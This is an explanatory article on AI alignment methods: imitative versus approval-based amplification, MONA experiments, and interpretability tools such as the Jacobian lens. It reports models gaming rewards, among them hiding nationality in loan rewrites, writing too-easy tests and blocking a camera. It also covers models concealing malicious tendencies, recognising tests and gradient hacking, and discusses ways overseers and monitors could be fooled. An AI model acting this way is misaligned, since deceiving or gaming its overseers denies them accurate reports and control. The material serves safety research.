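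### Why Christiano and Ought turned to approval

Christiano and Ought, a non-profit research group that tested amplification with people, both moved from imitation towards approval. A participant in a 2019 email exchange between supporters of the two approaches later summarised the reasons.

Christiano's main concern was that the assisted human might become too capable for M to imitate. Suppose the human and the target model produce a 30-step cost analysis that M is too small to follow. Trained to copy it as closely as possible, M might write 30 plausible steps with the wrong numbers. A rough estimate that M could get right would be more useful, but it might be further from the training answer. A person rating M's answers could prefer the rough estimate.

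The participant replied that the assisted human could simplify the training answers, as a teacher does for a child. The answers could get gradually harder until M stopped learning well, then get easier again. This would keep imitation workable, but M would learn only as much as it could imitate.

William Saunders, who worked with Ought, had a more practical reason for using approval. It needs smaller trees of people to complete a task, which makes human experiments easier. He wanted to use imitation where possible and thought approval might be much easier for some tasks. He also believed approval could be outer aligned but hadn't yet given a full argument for this.

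Hubinger favored staying with imitation because people can at least reason about what HCH consists of. He thought human approval was extremely likely to be gamed, since this already happens all the time. He also thought developers should put safety first and could probably accept a method that needs a constant factor more resources. Imitation also leaves other options open, since a developer could train a model to imitate HCH and then use it, in place of a human, to approve another model's answers or judge its debates.

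Saunders suggested ways to limit approval too. Automated checks could discard any answer outside a safe class, for example by requiring debaters to quote directly from a human-written text. A sceptical judge could reject anything they don't understand. These limits would probably help, but they would also rule out many of the unexpected answers that make approval attractive. Heavily restricted approval therefore has some of the same drawbacks as imitation.

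### FAR.AI's risk ratings

In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rated how likely a main system is to exploit a helper, meaning a model that helps train or check it. The ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgments and predate nearly all the experiments on training against detectors.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
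|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as recursive reward modelling or debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitative amplification gives the model little incentive to make copies of itself fail. The model is trained only to match answers, and because it consults those copies, it has a reason to avoid questions likely to make them fail. But its ability to make them fail is high, because it may know its own weaknesses and one bad answer could spread through the tree.

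The ratings support Hubinger's preference for imitation over reward, but they don't cover imitation combined with relaxed adversarial training. Because that version also trains M on the overseer's verdict, its rating should probably be closer to those of the reward-based methods.

### Experiments with short-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a form of approval at Google DeepMind. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and particularly with hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits early actions with rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on two immediate quantities:

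reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

Any long-term planning that training rewards therefore has to make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a small Gemini model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference to decide. With MONA, its score was close to the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

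In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from how far back training carried the rewards.

The protection depended on how the researchers produced the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, they let a frozen model make the decision and used its success as the approval for the rewritten text. The hidden signals came back, because the model being trained could earn approval by steering the frozen one. This result is a warning about an older idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which suggests that an overseer could rate actions with the help of hindsight, powerful computers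 and many assistants. Ratings made with hindsight are better informed, but they also reward any trick that produces a good-looking result.

Assistants can cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a more powerful predictor how useful an action will be. The predictor might detect the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it. Approval-based amplification is vulnerable to this because the person relies on the target model's advice. The person would need to know why the target model predicts that an answer will succeed, as well as its level of confidence.

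MONA supports replacing a reward that spans many steps with approval, but it doesn't answer Hubinger's objection to approval itself. The invented passenger forecast is a single-step hack, a kind that Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent. They suggest combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual answers. They also note that MONA removes a training incentive but doesn't guarantee that the model is myopic. A model that had acquired a long-range goal in some other way could still pursue it, so the overseer would still have to look for such goals.

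The results also narrow the claim that approval can reward ideas no human would produce. It can do so only if people can see an idea's merit when they read it. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty finding such a move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. They consider the risks from today's systems limited, so they don't recommend training those systems with MONA.

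*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a forum post by a critic of amplification, defends the idea of judging plans before anyone carries them out. A person who hasn't yet been manipulated will presumably reject a plan to manipulate them, even if they would approve of it afterwards. The post identifies two unsolved problems. An advanced system might need billions or trillions of judgments, so developers would have to train a substitute for the person, and the substitute could be wrong. The person also can't judge a plan that depends on science they don't know.

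*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such a substitute on a small scale. It reused one of the original experiments, in which an agent on a grid should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained with MONA and ideal approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the ideal approval with two trained models that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to the hack. The best version produced no hacking, but intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

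This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. Heath attributes the failure to training for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The two models had also learned from examples of the hack, and an overseer wouldn't have examples of a hack that nobody has discovered.

Amplification is meant to help a person judge unfamiliar science by letting each approved model help them judge the next. But the people in Shi and colleagues' study often accepted Gemini's mistakes, and approval-based amplification would reward such mistakes.

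## Where the scores assumed better interpretability tools

The overseer has to be able to read M's internals, whatever signal M learns from. Hubinger acknowledged in the comments on his survey that all the proposals need "at least some degree of interpretability to enable inner alignment to work". One reader found the survey vague about what its "transparency tools" were. The reader also suspected that defining success for such a tool would raise the alignment problem again, because a developer can misspecify a tool's job like any other objective.

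### Which scores depend on the tools

The survey applies four tests to each of the two versions, and four of the eight scores depend on tools for interpreting a network. The scores for outer alignment and performance competitiveness mostly don't, because they concern what HCH would do. Better tools wouldn't help a developer determine whether a tree of people is safe or whether it can reproduce a flash of insight. But these scores still depend on some perfect imitator of HCH being able to convince the overseer that it is harmless, which would be impossible if the tools were poor enough.

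Inner alignment depends on tools in both versions, and training competitiveness depends on them in part. Interpretability has little to do with how quickly M learns from written answers, but a lot to do with whether M passes its inspections. Hubinger wrote that what counts as transparent enough to pass "depends heavily on the specifics of the transparency tools". He gave much the same answer to whether a deceptive model could hide from its overseer. These are the assumptions behind the four scores, with the evidence up to late 2026:

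| Assumption | Score that depends on it | What a tool would have to show | What tools show now | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer can detect deception in a model that may hide it | Inner alignment, both versions | What M is aiming for, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test | Signs of planted deception, and of models recognising tests | Models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and hide it |
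| Training produces models transparent enough to pass | Training competitiveness, both versions | That no unreadable part of M could cause a catastrophe | Some readable structure forms without special training | Much of the network's activity lies outside that structure |
| Myopia is easier to verify than the absence of deception | Inner alignment, both versions | That M chooses answers by a fixed standard, whatever their later effects | Audits have looked for other faults | A definition precise enough to test |
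| Training on the verdict makes M more transparent, not less | Inner alignment and training competitiveness, relaxed adversarial training | That a fault has gone, according to a tool kept out of training | Fixed probes failed, and refitted probes did better | Long training runs and stronger overseers |
| Amp(M) can know more about M than M does | Inner alignment, relaxed adversarial training | What M would do on inputs that nobody can produce | Some reasoning that M doesn't report | Everything M knows that could affect its behaviour |

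### The trouble with testing for myopia

Hubinger hoped myopia would let the overseer avoid looking for deception directly. The survey refers to his earlier post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) for how to verify myopia. That post doesn't make clear whether myopia is a mathematical property that an algorithm could check or a looser label that a person would apply after looking at a tool's output.

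Hubinger replied that he guessed myopia, which was supposed to make the overseer's job manageable, would be easier to verify than non-deception, but "we still really just don't know". Finding out would take better transparency tools, a better understanding of the algorithms that models implement, and definitions of myopia that make sense for those algorithms.

A footnote in the survey describes a subtle way myopia could fail. M learns to match the answers of a person who consults it. If M also optimizes for how well it will match them later, it might give the person simpler advice to make their answers easier to predict. The advice would be less useful but wouldn't look dangerous, and the overseer would have to work out why it was simple.

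One possible test for myopia is to change what M believes about the later effects of its answer and see whether the answer changes. A change would not show that M is non-myopic, because M is imitating people who care about the effects of what they say. If a perfectly myopic M believed its advice would cause a panic, it would predict that a person would word the advice more carefully, and its answer would change too. The test would have to separate effects that influence the answer only because the imitated person cares about them from effects that influence it for other reasons, and that requires knowing how M uses the belief.

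### Inspection, training and architecture

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger distinguished three ways to make a model transparent:

- Inspection: the developers study the trained model with tools.
- Training: the developers reward the model for being easy to understand.
- Architecture: the developers design the network so that its structure is easier to understand.

He expected to need some combination of these, and wanted any method to keep working as models grew. He also described what an overseer should be able to find out. It should learn which facts about the world M relies on, including any that never appear in its answers, and which conditions affect M's decisions most. The overseer could then see if M behaves well only when it predicts that someone is checking. The overseer should also have a broad idea of what M would do in situations nobody can set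 up. If M searches among possible strategies, the overseer should know what M uses to choose between them.

His most detailed example combines all three methods. The developers build the network with separate parts for its world model, its search for good actions, and its objective. They inspect the network to check that each function has stayed in its own part, and reward M during training for keeping the parts readable. The overseer can then examine the objective directly, and only has to confirm that the other two parts don't favour some goals over others.

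Hubinger offered this on the assumption that the most competitive models carry out a coherent process of optimisation. A writer for an AI safety newsletter doubted that capable models would divide into a world model, a search and an objective, guessing that there are many ways to achieve intelligence without that structure. He thought such a system was fine to study for insight, but worried about proposing it as an actual plan. After someone replied that the idea was a minor part of the post, he dropped the criticism from his newsletter because he couldn't say clearly what was bothering him.

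The criticism still seems strong. Someone who inspects an ordinary network for a separate objective may find nothing, but that wouldn't show that the network has no goals. If developers build the separation into M's design, M may become less capable, or may learn to do some of its planning in the part meant for facts.

Hubinger's alternative was to train a model that only predicts, with no search and no objective, and have a person use its knowledge to make decisions. A reader asked how such a model could predict Apple's share price on the day the company reveals a new phone. To estimate whether Apple's engineers had solved some technical problem, a sufficiently accurate model might have to look for a solution itself. The survey raises a similar problem with microscope AI, since a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some kind of optimisation.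 This is hard to avoid in imitative amplification because M has to predict people who plan.

Another route is to build an agent from several black boxes whose interactions people can read. Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls this "open agency". Amp(M) already has some of this transparency, since an overseer can read each sub-question and reply about a transit plan. But M learns to give the final answer in one step, so training removes much of the readable process.

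A later forum post, *Transparency Trichotomy*, compares Hubinger's three methods by how well they would scale, which depends partly on how much human judgment they need. One commenter thought the three were fundamentally the same problem. The author partly agreed, but argued that the choice of method determines what kind of understanding researchers should look for. The author also conceded that the post made "~0 progress" on the hard problem of transparency.

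### What each proposal asks of its tools

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, responded to the survey by describing six ways in which the eleven proposals differ. Two of these are how much high-quality human judgment a proposal needs and how heavily it relies on language. Imitative amplification requires the most from its supervisors, because they have to produce good answers and not just recognise them, and in practice it relies heavily on language. Ngo thought it depended less on the choice of training environment than some other proposals did.

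Imitative amplification can be more or less structured, from a person asking M a few clarifying questions to a large hierarchy of copies. How much it sets models against each other depends on whether developers add adversarial training.

The remaining dimension is how much a proposal depends on interpretability. Ngo scored some proposals at zero, which conflicts with Hubinger's statement that they all need at least some interpretability. Microscope AI needs a detailed understanding of how a network works internally. Ngo expected adversarial training, including the relaxed version, to be harder still, because it needs tools that can generate examples of misbehaviour. Even a tool that explains what M is doing now may not show which unfamiliar situations would make it misbehave. Letting the adversary describe the situation helps, but the overseer then has to predict M's behaviour without seeing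 it.

Ngo also considered how often the tools have to run. In theory, people could analyse a microscope AI just once, while the tools for adversarial training have to run frequently throughout training. Intermittent oversight falls in between, with one inspection per round. A tool that takes a team of researchers two weeks to use might be adequate for microscope AI, slow for intermittent oversight and useless for computing a penalty in the loss.

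Gradient hacking, a danger mentioned in the survey in which a deceptive model might learn to influence how training changes it, could increase the demands on intermittent oversight. Hubinger argued in a forum discussion that an inspector would have to examine the whole training process to know whether this had happened. An inspector who looked only at the finished model could find nothing wrong and still miss how it came to be that way.

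Ngo preferred to evaluate a proposal by first asking how much it would help if certain assumptions were true, and then how likely they were to be true. Hubinger's survey evaluates the proposal on the assumption that better interpretability tools will exist, but mostly leaves open how likely that is.

### What the tools can read

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a new way of reading a model's internal activity, together with a comparison of existing methods. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the main options roughly as follows:

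| Tool | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one concept that the researcher has chosen | May pick up information that the network holds but doesn't use |
| Sparse dictionary | A set of features, found without labels, of which only a few are active at once | Training is expensive, and someone still has to interpret each feature |
| Attribution graph (circuit tracing) | The features that led to one output in one context | Doesn't show what the internal activity would generally lead the model to say |
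| Model trained to describe activity | A description in ordinary language | Costs more and may invent things that have no basis in the activity |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Can name only concepts that fit in a single token |

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is their own method. A language model processes text in layers, and at each token its state in a given layer is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measure how a small change to this list would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer ℓ:

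J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read a particular state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W converts them into scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the resulting list are those the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because a state might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text.

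The lens often shows concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For example, when a model reads suspicious search results, the list can show that it has detected an attempt to slip instructions into them. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns of activity that can be built from a few of these word directions. They found that the model could still write fluently with its J-space suppressed, but did poorly on more complex reasoning.

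Several of their results concern deception. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of its responses, even on prompts where it behaved normally. In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" indicated that a model had recognised the test. By suppressing those concepts, the researchers could bring out malicious tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed. An overseer could use the same technique on M, comparing its behaviour with and without the suspicion that it is being tested.

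In 2026, Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of comments from outside experts. They included Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired the paper. Neel Nanda, also in the collection, reported that he had replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, but he wasn't convinced of all the finer claims about the J-space. He expected the lens to be "useful (but limited)" in practice, for example to suggest explanations for strange behaviour during an audit.

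These results give some support to the assumption that training produces readable models. Nobody trained the models to have a J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it was already present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But Dehaene and colleagues point out that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer. Its share of what matters could be larger, since much of the rest may be routine processing. They also note that its patterns are spread across the same units that carry other information, which supports the newsletter writer's doubt that capable models will keep their functions in separate parts.

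There is also some evidence that an inspector can learn things about a model that the model can't report. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which Anthropic researchers compared how a model added two numbers with its own explanation of how it had done so, and found that the two had little in common. An overseer with a good trace of the calculation would know more about it than M could explain. That still falls far short of knowing more about M than M does, because M might use information that no trace has revealed.

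FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* makes a more hopeful argument for tools that read a model's internals. A monitor that sees only behaviour has to be capable enough to supervise the model, and can't detect knowledge the model doesn't reveal in its behaviour. A tool that uses the model's own representations could avoid the need for ever more capable monitors. FAR.AI reports promising early signs that such tools keep working when a model is under pressure to evade them, but says far more research is needed. If the argument is right, the overseer's tools might improve along with M, because a more capable M would have richer representations for them to use.

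### Concepts the lens can miss

An attempt to trick someone may involve ideas that no single token names. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words, and the reader has to realise that they belong together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. If its list for M includes "trick", M might be planning to trick the person, or it might be predicting how someone in HCH would warn the person about a trick. The overseer should reach opposite verdicts in these two cases, but would need another tool to tell them apart.

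The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and nobody knows whether those layers lack relevant content or the lens fails to detect it.

The most important limitation is that the lens may miss habitual behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" in its J-space with "French". When questioned, the model answered that the passage was in French and that the country's old currency was the franc. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so the information guiding its writing was evidently outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might work the same way if training had reinforced it enough. The lens might show M working out its first deception but show nothing once deceiving people had become routine.

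In another experiment, the researchers set out to change a model's behaviour through its J-space by training it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. On a deception benchmark, suppressing a set of these concepts raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed only part of the improvement. The rest may have depended on other words or on changes that the lens can't detect.

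Reading a state with the lens takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, which suits the frequent checks that relaxed adversarial training needs. Developers compute the matrices once for a finished model, but they would have to recompute them as a model changed during training. The lens reads only states that arise from actual inputs, so it can't by itself show what M would do if it saw the factors of RSA-2048.

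### Finding a fault and certifying that there is none

A tool can be very good at finding faults and still give little assurance when it finds none. One clear reading may be enough to show that a model has a fault, but the overseer can't rule out dangerous faults without reason to believe that the tools could detect all of them.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 models have a dangerous fault. In 700 of these, the fault involves activity that a tool can read, and the tool catches 95% of those 700. In the other 300, the fault is in activity that the tool can't read. The tool never flags a good model. It catches 665 faulty models and passes 335, along with the 9,000 good ones, so about 3.6% of the models that pass are faulty. Improving the tool until it catches every fault it can read lowers this only to about 3.2%. For only one in a million passing models to be faulty, the tool could miss no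 more than about one fault in 110,000.

The audits and the J-lens experiments mostly measure how well tools find faults that researchers planted. They provide much less evidence about what share of all possible faults the tools can find, because nobody has a complete list. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could be highly useful for monitoring, but wrote that they "do not feel comfortable making the stronger claim" that monitoring the J-space is enough.

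Hubinger thought a check after training could quite plausibly catch a model that had simply learned the wrong goal, like the one that heads for the green arrow, but was unlikely to catch a deceptive one. He argued elsewhere that if someone can hand you any model at all and ask whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". He therefore wanted training to prevent deception, which would leave fewer kinds of model for the tools to certify.

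Better tools may not remove every obstacle. Carlsmith suggests that a system more capable than people might think in concepts people can't grasp. Some of what a network computes might also have no explanation much shorter than the computation itself. Amplification helps somewhat with the first problem, because the overseer could ask a model to break an unfamiliar concept into simpler ones. It helps less with the second, because a person can't check an explanation too long to take in, and splitting it among many people brings back the errors that accumulate in a tree.

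Carlsmith also questions how much depends on reading a model's internals. People trust one another almost entirely because of how they behave. He can be confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though his friend has never had the chance. Researchers can also study an AI model's behaviour far more thoroughly than a person's, by running the model on a huge range of safe inputs, changing one detail at a time and repeating the tests throughout training. This might supply some of the evidence that Hubinger expected from transparency tools. Behavioural testing works less well for a model that recognises tests, and Carlsmith lists RSA-2048 among the situations that developers can't set up.
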